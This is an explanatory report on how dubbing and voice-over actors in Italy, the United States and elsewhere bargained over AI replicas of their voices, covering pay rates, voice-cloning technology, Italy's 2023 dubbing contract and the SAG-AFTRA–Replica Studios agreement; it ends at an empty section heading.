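# Dubbing, Voice-Over and Digital Replicas: How Voice Actors Bargained over AI Copies of Their Voices

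## How dubbing and voice-over work is done, paid for and copied

Dubbing replaces the spoken dialogue of a film, series or game with a performance in another language. Voice-over is recorded speech by a performer the audience does not see, as in advertisements, games, animation, audiobooks and announcements. Voice actors do both kinds of work, often as freelancers. Software can now use their recordings to make a digital replica, a computer model of an identifiable performer's voice that produces lines the performer never spoke. Between 2023 and 2026, voice actors in Italy, the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom bargained or campaigned over the terms on which companies may make and use these replicas. Those terms build on much older rules about hiring and pay.

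### From script to mix

When an American series is dubbed into French, a translator, called an adapter in the trade, first writes French dialogue that carries the meaning and fits the pauses and mouth movements on screen. *Tarifs minima recommandés* (2025), the rate card of ATAA, a French association of audiovisual translators, gives ten working days as the average for a 52-minute episode and three to four weeks for a 100-minute feature.

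A dubbing studio then casts the parts, and an artistic director runs the recording. The actors watch the scene and speak in time with it. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for film, television and radio performers, calls this working "to picture", whether the lines are spoken on or off camera. The actors voicing the two sisters may never record together, since an actor can ask to record alone. The actor who voices the neighbour will probably voice a couple of other small parts the same day. Other actors record crowd murmur, and the studio calls someone back if a line has to be redone. Finally, an engineer mixes the new voices with the original music and sound effects, leaving the picture unchanged.

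Actors usually contract with the studio, which works for a distributor, broadcaster or streaming service. In SAG-AFTRA's model dubbing contract, the employer is a "Producer" that makes dubbed soundtracks for foreign-language films.

The contract determines who owns the result. The *Netflix Dubbing Agreement Overview* from the American union SAG-AFTRA describes terms under which the producer pays the actor an extra 50 per cent along with the session fee and in return obtains all rights to show and distribute the dubbed film worldwide, in any medium, for ever. These rights concern the film, and for digital reproduction of the performer the overview refers to a separate section on artificial intelligence in the union's 2023 film and television contract. Many older contracts did not separate the two, and companies later relied on their wording to justify cloning actors' voices.

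### Sessions, lines and reuse

Performers' unions negotiate minimum rates, which American contracts call scale. A company bound by the contract must pay at least the minimum, and an actor may ask for more. The unit of payment differs by country.

Pay for French dubbing depends on how many lines of script an actor has. The French performers' union, SFA-CGT, published the current method in *Conditions de rémunérations des artistes interprètes au 1er janvier 2023* (2023). For television and streaming, an actor with six lines or fewer earns a flat 121.73 euros for a half-day, which may include three roles. An actor with between 51 and 110 lines earns 6.00 euros a line, so 60 lines pay 360 euros. Above 110 lines, the rate per line falls as the part grows, to about 5.64 euros at 200 lines. For films made for cinema release, an actor with at least 45 lines earns 7.26 euros for every line. Since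 2023, the cinema rate has also applied to films made for streaming platforms if they open in a cinema anywhere in the world.

American dubbing actors are paid by the hour. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Netflix Dubbing Agreement Wage Table*, the minimum rate from July 2025 to June 2026 was 103 dollars an hour. The table gives a three-hour minimum call, but the union's dubbing committee had already accepted a two-hour minimum for productions from July 2024. Members had told the committee that keeping dubbing work in the United States was imperative. SAG-AFTRA's *Netflix Minimum Call* (2024) explains that the committee accepted the change partly to prepare the ground for AI protections in later talks with Netflix. An actor on a two-hour call therefore earned 206 dollars for the session and 103 dollars for the rights, or 309 dollars in total, before the producer's pension and health contributions.

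Residuals are further payments owed when a work is reused or sold on, and a buyout is a single payment for all future uses. The union's wage table lists the extra 50 per cent, or 103 dollars, under "Residuals", but in substance it is a buyout at a fixed price, because the actor receives it once, at the session, and gets nothing afterwards however long the series runs.

In advertising, by contrast, SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contract Rates* (2025) sets one price for the session and separate prices for each kind of use, including cable, YouTube, cinemas and gaming platforms. Foreign use costs three times the session fee for the United Kingdom, twice the fee for Europe and one session fee for Japan. Corporate narration is closer to the dubbing model. The payroll firm XR's *2025-28 SAG-AFTRA Corporate/Educational and Non-Broadcast Contract Rates* reproduces a rate sheet that lists 550 dollars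 for the first hour and 161 for each further half-hour in the lower category.

When a digital replica produces the lines, a per-line rate can still apply because the lines can be counted, but an hourly fee cannot because there is no recording session. If a buyout is worded broadly enough to cover replicas, the actor has no later payment to negotiate.

### How software copies a voice

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes how speech generation works. A text-to-speech system first analyses written text to work out pronunciation, rhythm and emphasis. In current systems, a neural network then uses that analysis to predict the acoustic features of the speech, and a component called a vocoder converts those features into an audio signal. An ordinary system speaks in a generic voice. Voice cloning adds a second input, a sample of a particular person speaking, so that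 the output sounds like that person. Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One actor performs the line, and the software re-renders the performance in somebody else's voice.

The sample can now be just a few seconds long. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that its system clones a voice from three seconds of audio, without further training on that speaker. The system can reduce the clip to a speaker embedding, a set of numbers that characterises the voice, and generate new speech to match. It can also take the clip and its transcript as an example to continue, which preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a study aimed at creating artificial recordings of people with a motor speech disorder, also describes current models as needing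 only seconds of reference audio.

Three seconds of recorded speech is enough to make a rough copy of a voice, but it may not be enough to reproduce a performance. The dysarthria researchers treated it as an open question whether cloning keeps the traits that distinguish their speakers or smooths them away. The short sample matters for bargaining because a voice actor's showreel, or one online advertisement, is more than enough material, so a company can make a rough copy without having the actor in a studio or on a contract. The fastest version of the Qwen system starts to produce sound 97 milliseconds after it receives text, which is quick enough for real-time generation, in which a game character speaks new lines while someone is playing.

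### Dubbing without a session

AI dubbing chains several such tools together. Hong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PS-TTS*, describe a typical sequence, and the kitchen scene would pass through it like this:

1. Software splits the soundtrack into speech and background music.
2. Speech recognition transcribes the dialogue and records when each word occurs.
3. Another component groups the lines by speaker, so that the sisters and the neighbour stay apart.
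4. Machine translation produces a draft in the new language.
5. A language model rewrites the draft until it fits the time available.
6. Text-to-speech speaks the lines in a cloned voice, and the system mixes them back with the music.

In the fifth step, a language model does the adapter's job. Hong and colleagues had the model paraphrase each line, up to sixty times, until its predicted length was within about a third of a second of the original and its meaning was still close. They then generated sixty more versions and chose the one whose vowels best matched those in the source, since vowels are the easiest sounds to see on a speaker's lips. A variant also took into account how well each version kept the meaning, because the version that best matches the lips is often not the best translation.

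The system outperformed human voice actors in dubbing between Korean and English on automatic measures of how well the sound matches the mouth and how natural the audio is likely to seem. These measures do not assess acting, which is a large part of what a casting director pays for.

Dubbing can match speech to lip movements by adjusting the words, as Hong and colleagues do, or by altering the picture. In *VidDub*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use software that redraws the speaker's mouth to suit the new speech. It had the best lip-sync scores in all 15 language groups of a 498-clip test. In *X-Dubbing*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue against redrawing because the altered mouth can clash with the speaker's head movements and gestures, and because every language then needs its own video file, where a streaming service would otherwise attach several audio tracks to one picture.

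Choi and colleagues' alternative has two parts, a "Dubbing Translator" and a "Voice Actor", a speech model that follows the pauses and lip movements of the original video. The researchers trained the system on translated talks and about 200 hours of English video clips, without any paired recordings of originals and dubs, so dubbing actors could not have held it up by withholding their past work. The system models the new voice on the original speaker's audio. If a studio dubbed the kitchen scene this way, French viewers would hear something like the American actresses speaking French, and the French actresses would lose the job even though nobody had copied their voices. However, the researchers tested the system on recorded talks, translated from French to English, which are much easier to dub than a quarrel.

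### Four things a company can do with a voice

Contracts on AI treat four activities differently, though they can look alike from outside.

Editing changes an existing recording. An engineer may trim a breath or move a line by half a second to match the lip movements on screen, and the result is still the actor's performance. Studios did this long before generative AI. Assembling a new sentence from old syllables is no longer editing, so contracts have to define where editing ends.

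A digital replica produces new performances in a voice that listeners could recognise. The performer can be asked for permission and the lines can be counted, so consent and pay can both be tied to particular uses. Informed consent, meaning permission given after the performer has learned specifically what the replica is for, makes most sense here.

Training is harder to bargain over. The Qwen model was trained on more than five million hours of speech, and no listener could pick out one contributor. Developers have often not asked speakers for permission. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) traces how speech datasets grew from small, controlled studio recordings to collections such as VoxCeleb, which has more than a million clips of celebrities that researchers took from YouTube. The paper lists voice actors among the groups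 most at risk of having their voices misused, because so much of their work is easy to find online. A developer can also produce a replica directly by training a finished model further on one actor's recordings.

A synthetic voice copies no identifiable person. A user of the Qwen system, for example, can create one by typing a description. No performer can claim that a company has taken their voice, though the model could not speak without training on people's speech. A union can still bargain over whether a company may use such a voice in a role it would otherwise have given to a person, and on what conditions.

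### Who bargains

SAG-AFTRA is a trade union that negotiates standard contracts with employers, known as collective agreements. A producer who signs one accepts its minimum terms for every performer on the job. In France, unions bargain with Ficam, an employers' federation that represents the dubbing companies. The preamble to *IDCC 2717 Avenant salaires* (2022) records that the two sides met several times to update a national pay agreement for dubbing from 2013. Ficam's *CCN n°3252 Annexe 1 Presta AV version au 01.04.2025* (2025) shows that the special dubbing agreements were still part of the wider industry collective agreement in April 2025.

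Professional associations have less power. They can publish advice, model clauses and recommended fees, as the French adapters do, and hope that clients follow them. Even this can be legally risky for freelancers, because competition law forbids businesses to fix prices together and may treat a self-employed actor as a business.

In Ireland, the actors' union, Irish Actors' Equity, had for at least fifteen years agreed terms with the Institute of Advertising Practitioners in Ireland, whose roughly 44 member agencies handled about 95 per cent of the country's advertising spending. Their 2002 agreement set fees by station for the first year's use of a radio voice-over, from 140 euros on the national broadcaster's RTÉ/2FM down to 22 euros on local radio. The Competition Authority (2004) began investigating in March 2003, and in a decision of 31 August 2004 it treated the fees as price-fixing.

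Equity argued that the fees were only suggestions. The Authority found that the parties used them, and noted that under the agreement any actor offered less was to consult the union's secretary first. It added that even a recommendation could break the law. The decision depended on whether the actors were "undertakings", the legal word for businesses. The Authority concluded that most of them were, since they could work for several agencies at once and turn jobs down, and generally had neither holiday pay nor job security. Much of this list also describes why the actors wanted a union. Equity and the Institute committed to stop fixing fees for self-employed actors, and the Authority closed the case without going to court. Equity kept the right to bargain for actors who were employees.

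The effects went beyond radio. In the Irish Senate's debate on the *Competition (Amendment) Bill 2016* (2016), a member who had advised trade unions as a barrister said a "chilling effect" had reached actors in filmed commercials and could reach journalists, photographers and building workers. European law had begun to shift by then. Irish Equity's *Freelance Workers to Regain Union Rights* describes a very similar Dutch dispute over freelance musicians, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2014 that "false self-employed" people, who in practice work under an employer's direction, may bargain as workers do.

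Parliament changed the Irish rule on 7 June 2017, almost thirteen years after the decision. The Oireachtas' *Competition (Amendment) Act 2017* (2017) exempts collective bargaining by voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists from the ban on price-fixing. Unions for other freelancers must apply to the minister and show, among other things, that an exemption would have little or no economic effect on the market.

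The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements*, adopted on 29 September 2022, concern the solo self-employed, people who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. Collective agreements covering some of them fall outside the EU ban on anticompetitive agreements because their position resembles that of workers. These include people who earn at least half of their work income from a single client over one or two years, work alongside a client's employees on the same tasks, or work through a digital labour platform.

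A dubbing actor who moves between studios may well fail the income test, so the second half of the guidelines is more useful to them. In it, the Commission undertakes not to act against freelancers' agreements on working conditions where the other side is much stronger. It presumes this when the client has an annual turnover above two million euros or at least ten staff, or when the clients in the negotiation represent a whole industry. A streaming service easily meets the size thresholds. The Commission also will not act against agreements that performers reach under national laws implementing the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, which entitles them to "appropriate and proportionate" pay when they license or transfer their rights.

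The European Commission's guidelines remove an antitrust threat to freelance actors but create no right to bargain, so a studio that refuses to meet the actors does not breach them. They state how the Commission will apply the law, but the Court of Justice can interpret it differently. *Antitrust* (2022), the press release that accompanied the guidelines, promises a review by 2030. The guidelines have no force in the United Kingdom, which had already left the EU when they were issued.

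## Italy's national dubbing contract of 2023

At the start of 2023, a national contract from 2008 still governed Italian dubbing. It set minimum terms for the actors, dialogue adapters, directors and assistants who make the Italian versions of foreign films and series. ANICA, the film industry's employers' association, negotiates the contract with three unions, Slc-Cgil, Fistel-Cisl and Uilcom-Uil. ANAD, the national association of dubbing actors, does not sign the contract, but it joined the unions' strike in 2023 and has campaigned on AI since then.

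### The strike and the agreement

On 17 February 2023 the unions accused the employers of stalling on the contract's renewal (Uilcom, *Comunicato iniziative cineaudiovisivo*, 2023). Four days later the dubbing workers went on strike. The unions had planned to strike for a week but extended the action to 14 March, according to MultiLingual's *Dubbing professionals on strike in Italy*. About 2,500 people worked in the industry, and We Are Actors listed their demands as higher wages, a less frenzied pace and protection against digital dubbing. Standard rates had not changed for 15 years, according to Vivarelli (2023) in *Variety*.

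The complaint about AI concerned releases, the forms in which actors sign over rights in their recordings. Christian Iansante, the Italian voice of Bradley Cooper and Ewan McGregor, told reporters that before accepting a job, actors had to give up the rights to their voices forever and everywhere, including for use in AI. He believed somebody had already cloned his voice for a clip of an animated series he had never dubbed. He expected software to take over voice-over and documentaries soon, but thought acting was different. CineNotes (2023), a cinema trade bulletin, reported his remarks.

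The strikers had some leverage because Italian audiences are used to dubbing. La Voce di New York (2023) cited surveys showing that 85 per cent of Italian viewers preferred it to subtitles. After three weeks the actors went back to work and talks began. According to Italy Magazine, ANICA announced that both sides would leave the 2008 contract's rules on releases unchanged until they reached a new agreement. This was apparently the strike's first result on voice rights, though it only kept the existing rules in place. We Are Actors' *How SAG-AFTRA Strike Could Help the Cause of Italy's Embattled Actors* reported that the main issues were still unresolved by the summer.

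ANICA and the unions reached a tentative deal on the night of 31 July. A national assembly of dubbing workers approved it by a large majority on 2 August, and the unions ended the "state of agitation" (a formal notice of dispute) that they had maintained throughout the talks. Uilcom (2023) told its members that the deal ended a 15-year standstill and restored renewals every three years. The parties expected to finish writing the full text by the end of September but did not sign until 6 December.

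The strike probably did much to end the standstill, since serious talks followed within weeks. Its effect on the AI clause is harder to establish. Cinemaitaliano.info's *Raggiunto accordo su contratto doppiatori* (2023) set out the August terms, including inflation increases spread over three years, new job descriptions and a body to monitor how companies applied the contract. Neither that article nor Uilcom's bulletin mentioned AI. Either the negotiators had agreed on AI without announcing it, or they drafted the clause in the autumn, when Hollywood's actors were on strike partly over the same subject. By December, ANICA and the unions were presenting "an entire article dedicated to artificial intelligence" as one of the contract's main new features, in a joint note published by MIA Market.

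The contract also introduced a slower pace of work, with higher pay to make up for it. A parallel agreement, which the same unions signed on 15 December with associations of small and artisan firms, sets out such a system in detail. Chiara Trotta, a doctoral researcher in labour law, explains in Galli and Cairoli's *Osservatorio contrattazione collettiva* (2024) that it covers self-employed workers, who receive an attendance fee for each shift plus a sum for each line of script. A line is at most 50 typed characters. For a foreign film, an actor may record no more than 130 lines a shift. A company may exceed this cap by up to 10 per cent, but it must then take the same number of lines off other shifts on that film.

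These limits protect actors and the quality of the work, but they also make human dubbing more expensive relative to software. Five dubbing associations (ADID, ANAD, AIDAC, AIPAD and ANFD) told the Chamber of Deputies in early 2024 that about 80 per cent of a dubbing company's budget goes on pay. Their memorandum, *Audizione nell'ambito dell'indagine conoscitiva*, described current AI dubbing as a sort of spoken subtitling and warned that a sufficiently mature version would destroy the trade within months.

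### Article 22

The article is titled "Intelligenza Artificiale e Cessione Diritti" (artificial intelligence and transfer of rights). It opens with a statement of principle in which the parties accept that technology is changing dubbing and agree that creative work needs protection. They then anticipate a specific agreement on the transfer of rights. The rest of the article applies only until that agreement exists.

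Under the first operative rule, a transfer of rights in an actor's recorded voice, or in an adapter's text, is valid only for the audiovisual product for which they made it, unless there is a specific agreement. Ministero della cultura's *Criteri interpretativi in merito all'applicazione delle disposizioni in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) reproduces this rule almost word for word. The company may still exploit and promote that product in every form, medium and channel, "for any purpose".

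If an actress dubs a character in an American series, the distributor can sell the dubbed episodes to a broadcaster, stream them for decades and cut trailers from them without asking her again. It cannot use her voice in a car advertisement, or have a replica of it read an audiobook, without her consent. It is less clear whether the distributor needs her consent to use her voice in a second season, because the wording does not settle whether "product" means an episode, a season or the whole series.

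The second rule bans the use of actors' voices for AI training. It makes unlawful any text and data mining, the automated extraction of patterns from large collections of material, and any sampling to develop or train machine-learning algorithms. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes modifying an actor's voice, reworking it or using it "in any other form" for that purpose. In the ministry's version, the exception for a specific agreement applies to the transfer of rights and is not repeated for training. However, Trotta describes the training ban as also applying until the parties reach their agreement on rights, so later bargaining could replace it.

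The dubbing contract presumably still allows ordinary editing. The contract for film and television actors, signed on 20 December 2023, explicitly exempts post-production work, including changes to the soundtrack, that does not significantly alter the performer's image through AI. The ministry quotes no such exemption for dubbing, but a studio that moves a dubbed line by half a second hardly needs one, because it is still using the voice for the product it was recorded for.

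Copying a voice within the same production is a harder case. Ingrao (2025), in *Dagli algoritmi alla IA agentica*, reads the Italian performers' contracts as banning voice cloning. The wording supports this where a company trains a model on an actor's recordings, but current systems can imitate a voice without such training. A company could argue that generating three replacement lines for the same film this way trains nothing and stays within the original product. Actors could answer that "sampling" covers this, and that transferring rights in a recording does not give the company permission to make new ones. The article does not settle the question.

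### What the clause leaves out

Article 22 sets no price for using a replica that an actress has agreed to, either per generated line or when the company uses the replica again. It also doesn't make clear who can give permission. A "specific agreement" might be a union settlement or a form that an actress signs on the morning of the session, which is close to what the strikers had complained about. Silvio Bologna, a labour lawyer writing in Balletti and Santucci's *Digitalizzazione e frammentazione organizzativa delle imprese* (2026), reads the contracts as pointing to a framework agreement that individual deals would have to follow.

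Breaches are also hard to detect, because an actor cannot tell from a finished voice model which recordings went into it. The contract provides for a joint guarantee committee of employers and unions, which Ingrao describes as responsible for monitoring the bans and collecting information on the technology. The parties can raise suspicions with the committee, but they would still need evidence from inside a company.

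The ban is also limited because, as Ingrao points out, a collective agreement of this kind binds only its signatories and the companies that adhere to it, and cannot impose fines or keep a product off the market. A company bound by the contract that trains a model on its actors' recordings faces the usual consequences of a breach, but an AI developer outside the contract does not breach it by taking the dubbed film from the internet.

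Copyright law governs those outside the contract, and it is more permissive than Article 22. Università Europea di Roma's *Risoluzione Mollicone 7-00290 sulla tutela del diritto d'autore* (2025), a memorandum to the Chamber of Deputies from the university's innovation law laboratory, describes the two European exceptions for text and data mining. Research bodies with lawful access may mine material for scientific research, and Italian law voids any contract term to the contrary. A linguistics project could therefore analyse dubbing recordings despite Article 22. Anyone else, including a commercial AI company, may mine material it can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For material published online, the reservation must be machine-readable, so a paragraph in a labour contract is not enough.

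The article protects an actress's voice, but its largest gap is that it does not guarantee a human will get the part. A distributor could still dub the series in the cloned voice of the original American actress or in a synthetic voice.

### Was Italy the only country?

ANAD's claim that Italy was the only country to obtain such a clause is wrong if it means bargained protection against AI, because SAG-AFTRA's contract with the Hollywood studios also contains terms on AI copies of performers. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 8 November 2023, four weeks before the Italian signing, and the union's board approved it two days later with 86 per cent of the vote. On 6 December, the day ANICA and the Italian unions signed, Fortune (2023) reported that SAG-AFTRA's members had ratified the deal.

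Italy's 2023 contract was a national agreement specifically for dubbing, and it banned AI training on dubbing actors' voices by default. The American contract relies mainly on consent and pay for digital replicas and does not generally ban AI training. Italy's film and television actors had a very similar clause to the dubbing actors' two weeks later.

### Companies that did not apply the contract

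A year after the signing, the unions were accusing employers of ignoring the contract on ordinary pay. At a meeting on 25 November 2024, they told ANICA's branch for technical companies that they had received several reports from workers. Their checks had found companies offering individual contracts below the agreed minimum rates. Slc Cgil, Fistel Cisl and Uilcom Uil's *Applicazione CCNL Doppiaggio* (2024), dated 12 December, called this unlawful and unfair to companies that paid properly, and said it taught distributors to award dubbing work mainly on the basis of the lowest bid.

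The statement did not allege a breach of Article 22, but it still matters for AI because underpayment is easier to prove than a breach of that article. An actor can compare an offer with the published rates, but outsiders cannot readily see what a company does with old recordings.

The unions and ANICA's technical companies agreed to activate the joint guarantee committee and its monitoring body, which were meant to police the AI clause but had not yet started work. The unions also wanted to involve labour inspectors and meet the distributors who commission dubbing, and they planned to meet two of the artisan employers' associations on 17 December. The outcome of these steps is unclear.

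In February 2025, ANAD launched the campaign "Difendiamo l'Intelligenza Artistica" (let us defend artistic intelligence) with a video of six actresses and six actors known for dubbing foreign stars. Its president, Daniele Giuliani, asked the government and the European Union for urgent, concrete measures, according to Cinemaitaliano.info's *Appello dei doppiatori italiani contro l'Intelligenza Artificiale*. One of the twelve, Luca Ward, has also filed his voice as a sound trademark. A resolution in the Chamber of Deputies called for the government to require explicit consent for all training data. Lawyers at the Università Europea di Roma traced that request to the dubbing contract's near-absolute ban and objected that a general consent rule would conflict with the European exceptions.

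### Article 22 and public film money

The tax credit for Italian film and television productions gave the contract a stronger means of enforcement. A ministerial decree of 10 July 2024 made the credit conditional on contract clauses that let authors and performers, expressly including dubbing actors and dialogue adapters, refuse the use of their work, image or performance by generative AI. In guidelines of 24 April 2025, the culture ministry's film directorate explained how it would check this. It cited the film actors' contract as a source of principles, restated Article 22 and then set its own conditions.

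These conditions fill some of the gaps in Article 22:

- A producer may not train a generative model to make a digital replica of an actor without the actor's explicit consent.
- If the actor consents, the pay must be in proportion to what the actor would have earned by giving the performance in person.
- The producer may not sell an actor's voice to AI companies that want to develop general-purpose models for the public.
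- The actor must receive detailed information about the extent and purpose of any use in generative AI models.

The same consent and pay rules apply to what the ministry calls "synthetic performers", figures assembled from parts of real actors. The definition excludes voices that do not copy anyone.

The pay rule is easy to apply to dubbing because the industry already counts lines. If a replica speaks 60 lines, the producer can calculate the pay for 60 lines at the actor's rate. The producer should arguably add the attendance fee too, since the actor would have received one for coming to the studio.

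But the ministry also allows the ordinary fee to cover AI use of a voice within the same work, for production, distribution, promotion and internal analysis. Producers therefore have good reason to call a process AI-assisted production, which may cost them nothing extra, rather than a replica. This leaves much the same uncertainty about new lines in the same film as Article 22 does.

The ministry's sanction is the loss of the credit. A production also loses it if the parties sign a side letter that changes the required terms, which is a useful rule because workers in the trade had complained of compulsory releases. For a production that relies on the credit, losing it is a far more immediate threat than a lawsuit by one actor. Officials examine the contracts, so nobody has to prove what a model was trained on. But this check would not reveal a producer that signs contracts with the right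 wording and ignores them in practice.

Its reach is also limited, because the scheme supports national productions, while most dubbing work is on Italian versions of foreign titles, whose producers normally have no such credit to lose. The American series with the two sisters would fall outside it. The guidelines are also the directorate's own interpretation, and it reserved the right to revise them in response to new laws, new technology or further agreements between unions and employers.

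### The 2025 AI law and the next renewal

Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, took effect that October and created a criminal offence that expressly mentions voices. Anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading AI-falsified or AI-altered images, videos or voices without that person's consent faces one to five years in prison if the material could deceive people about its authenticity. Unlike Article 22, the offence applies to everyone, whether or not they have employed actors.

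It is aimed at deepfakes, however, and is poorly suited to labour disputes. A dubbed film that openly credits a synthetic voice may deceive nobody, and an actor who has lost work would still have to show unjust harm. The law also confirmed that AI developers may mine text and data for training within the existing copyright exceptions, and made mining in breach of those rules an offence. It did not turn the contract's ban into a general requirement of consent or set pay for replicas.

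Bologna's account, published in 2026, still describes the specific agreement on rights that Article 22 anticipated as something to hope for. The renewed contract was for three years, so it would expire in December 2026 if the term began at signing. In case its successor was late, the negotiators provided for a pay adjustment in the first period after expiry. It is unclear whether they have since reopened Article 22 or whether anyone has enforced it against a company.

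## The Replica Studios agreement of January 2024

On 9 January 2024, SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios announced a contract that set prices for digital replicas at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Italy's dubbing contract, which the Italian unions had signed about a month earlier, banned AI training on actors' recordings but set no price for a replica. Replica Studios was an Australian company founded in 2018 that sold AI-generated voices for games, animation and e-learning. Game Developer named Crytek and Hangar 13 among the game studios Replica had worked with.

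This was the union's first contract with a company that sells AI voices. It covered only Replica and the game makers that licensed voices from it, and actors who did not want to work with AI could ignore it. It was therefore much narrower than the Italian contract. Part of the dispute that followed came from actors who thought it was broader than it was.

### Making a replica and licensing it

The agreement consists of a development contract, under which Replica records an actor and builds a replica of the actor's voice, and a licensing contract, under which a game maker pays to use the replica (GameSpot, *SAG-AFTRA Releases Full Terms Of AI Voice Agreement After Backlash From Members*, 2024).

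Replica Studios pays the actor a standard session fee for the development stage, and pays again if the actor lets it keep using the replica after a set period. It may also build a replica from old recordings if the actor agrees and is paid at least one session fee. If the actor has died, the estate can agree instead.

At the licensing stage, actors have the right to know which game will use their voice before they approve the use. They can also rule out profanity, sexual scenes, and religious, political or controversial material. A studio may pay to use the replica for placeholder dialogue before production begins, but it must pay the actor more if any of those lines appear in the released game.

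The licence covers scripted lines only. A studio that wanted real-time generation would have to negotiate it separately. Animated films and television series fall outside the agreement.

Every use had a time limit, and an extension required the actor's consent and often a further payment. Replicas had to be deleted once the project or contract ended, according to Game Developer. Replica could also pay to use an actor's recordings for training for up to three years, including to train a foundational model, the general speech model that individual replicas are built on. A time limit is easier to enforce on a replica than on a foundational model, because a company can delete one actor's replica but usually cannot remove one actor's contribution from a model trained on many.

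SAG-AFTRA also promised performers a chance to opt out of their replica's continued use in new works, which implies that games already made with it would keep the voice.

The game maker generates the lines but never hired the actor, so an actor whose only contract was with Replica might have had no claim against the company using the voice. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor who chaired the union's bargaining committee for games, told the news site Aftermath, in *SAG-AFTRA’s AI Voice Acting Deal Was A Powder Keg Waiting To Go Off*, that Replica's licences would have to require developers to honour the protections and the pay.

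### The price of 900 lines

A game maker pays for a replica in blocks of 300 lines or 3,000 words. If a replica voices a main character with 900 lines averaging ten words or fewer, the first 300 lines cost $1,031.75 and each further 300 cost $956.75, or $2,945.25 in all. Deferred payments of $125 and $175 bring the actor's total to $3,245.25, before benefit contributions.

These figures come from the rates for live game work. The wage table for the union's game contract, published by SAG-AFTRA (2020), gives $956.75 as the last minimum for a four-hour voice session, with bonuses of $75 for the first session, $125 for the second and $175 for the third. The fee for the replica's first block is one session fee plus the $75 bonus. A live actor who needed three sessions for the part would therefore earn the same $3,245.25. Employers under the game contract also paid 16.5 per cent towards health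 and retirement benefits, according to SAG-AFTRA's guide to it.

The 300-line block has a precedent too. Law Insider's *Limited Integration* reproduces a clause from the union's contracts for independent games that lets an employer reuse an actor's work in another game of the same franchise for one session fee per 300 lines, or part of 300. The negotiators seem to have priced a replica's new lines as if they were reused recordings.

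Whether the replica is cheaper than the actor depends on how quickly the actor works. Courtenay Taylor, who played the female lead in *Fallout 4*, told the NZ Herald that she had recorded 13,000 lines in around 55 sessions, or about 236 a session. At that pace, 900 lines would take four sessions. The table applies the minimum rates to her pace and to a much faster one.

| How the 900 lines are made | Sessions or blocks | Session or block fees | Bonuses | Total |
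|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 3 | $2,870.25 | $375 | $3,245.25 |
| Live actor, 300 lines a session | 3 | $2,870.25 | $375 | $3,245.25 |
| Live actor, 236 lines a session | 4 | $3,827.00 | $550 | $4,377.00 |
| Live actor, 450 lines a session | 2 | $1,913.50 | $200 | $2,113.50 |

The break-even point is 300 lines in four hours, or one finished line every 48 seconds, including retakes. A studio recording a demanding lead role at Taylor's pace would save about a quarter of the actor's fee by using a replica. A studio recording short, simple lines would pay more for the replica than for the actor. Either way, using a replica would save the cost of the recording studio, the engineer and the director's time in the session.

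The deal is attractive to the actor whose voice is copied, who earns the same money or a little less without performing those lines, and whose replica can be in several games at once. The actor who would otherwise have got the part receives nothing. Nathan Grayson of Aftermath raised this objection at the time, and asked where newcomers would learn the job if software spoke the background chatter. Some actors get into the business through this modest work. Under the live contract, a producer paid the same $956.75 for a session in which one performer could supply up to 20 such background voices.

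### The dispute over who approved it

The union described the contract in its announcement as "Approved by affected members of the union's voiceover performer community". Within hours, well-known game actors replied that they had never heard of it. Steve Blum, the voice of Spike Spiegel in *Cowboy Bebop*, wrote that he made most of his living from games and that nobody he knew of in the community had approved the deal. GameSpot reported that Elias Toufexis, who plays Adam Jensen in the *Deus Ex* series, said no one had asked him or, as far as he could see, any of his peers. Erika Ishii, of *Destiny 2*, asked whether any of the members who approved it were working voice actors.

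Some critics of the agreement thought the union had settled with the major game companies, against which members had authorised a strike in 2023, but those talks were still going on. Others understood the deal and objected anyway. Allegra Clark, who has voiced characters in *Genshin Impact* and *Apex Legends*, called it "unbelievably shady" to approve such a contract during those talks, when game actors had been working under an expired agreement for more than a year and would get no vote.

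The next day SAG-AFTRA published the full contract, a summary and a Q&A, and held an online town hall. It said its Interactive Media Negotiating Committee had negotiated the contract in a process "years in the making". The union never holds a union-wide vote on a contract with a single employer, and its constitution allows the executive committee to approve such contracts. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, also defended the deal in TechRadar's *SAG-AFTRA announces deal with AI company*, saying it built on terms that 80 per cent of members had approved a month earlier.

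The procedural answer holds up. Elmaleh, who chaired the games committee, was a working voice actor, so some affected members had plainly been involved. Crabtree-Ireland's answer is weaker. He was apparently referring to the December 2023 ratification of the Hollywood film and television contract, in which members were deciding what film studios could do with replicas. Nobody had asked them about licensing game voices through a technology company. The announcement's wording also made the misunderstanding more likely, since most readers would take "affected members" to mean the people who do the work, not a committee. When SAG-AFTRA announced its next two AI voice deals, its published answers to questions named the committees that had approved them.

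### Why the union dealt with an AI company at all

SAG-AFTRA mainly argued that the market already existed, and that foreign and non-union companies were setting terms that were at best below what members expected and at worst "highly exploitative". Some members wanted to ban AI, others were eager for the income, and the union thought those who took part should have a contract. Elmaleh and Crabtree-Ireland added that such agreements would give the union a roadmap for getting the same protections from other employers.

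There was good evidence that voices were already being copied without permission. Tara Strong, one of the busiest voices in American animation, told Aftermath that websites were already offering her characters' voices and that she could not keep track of them all, even with legal letters. Replica's chief executive, Shreyas Nivas, told Fortune (2024) that some competitors were training on voices taken from the internet without permission. Nivas had an obvious interest in saying so, but the history of speech datasets supports his claim.

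Consent is the harder part of the argument. Caroline Kwan, an actor and SAG-AFTRA member, told Aftermath that most actors lack the leverage to refuse because they fear losing the job and future ones. The Replica contract lets an actor turn down a game but doesn't require studios to hire actors who do. An actor with Blum's career can probably refuse, but one still looking for a second credit may not feel able to, and a minimum rate helps that actor more than a right of approval does.

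### What became of Replica

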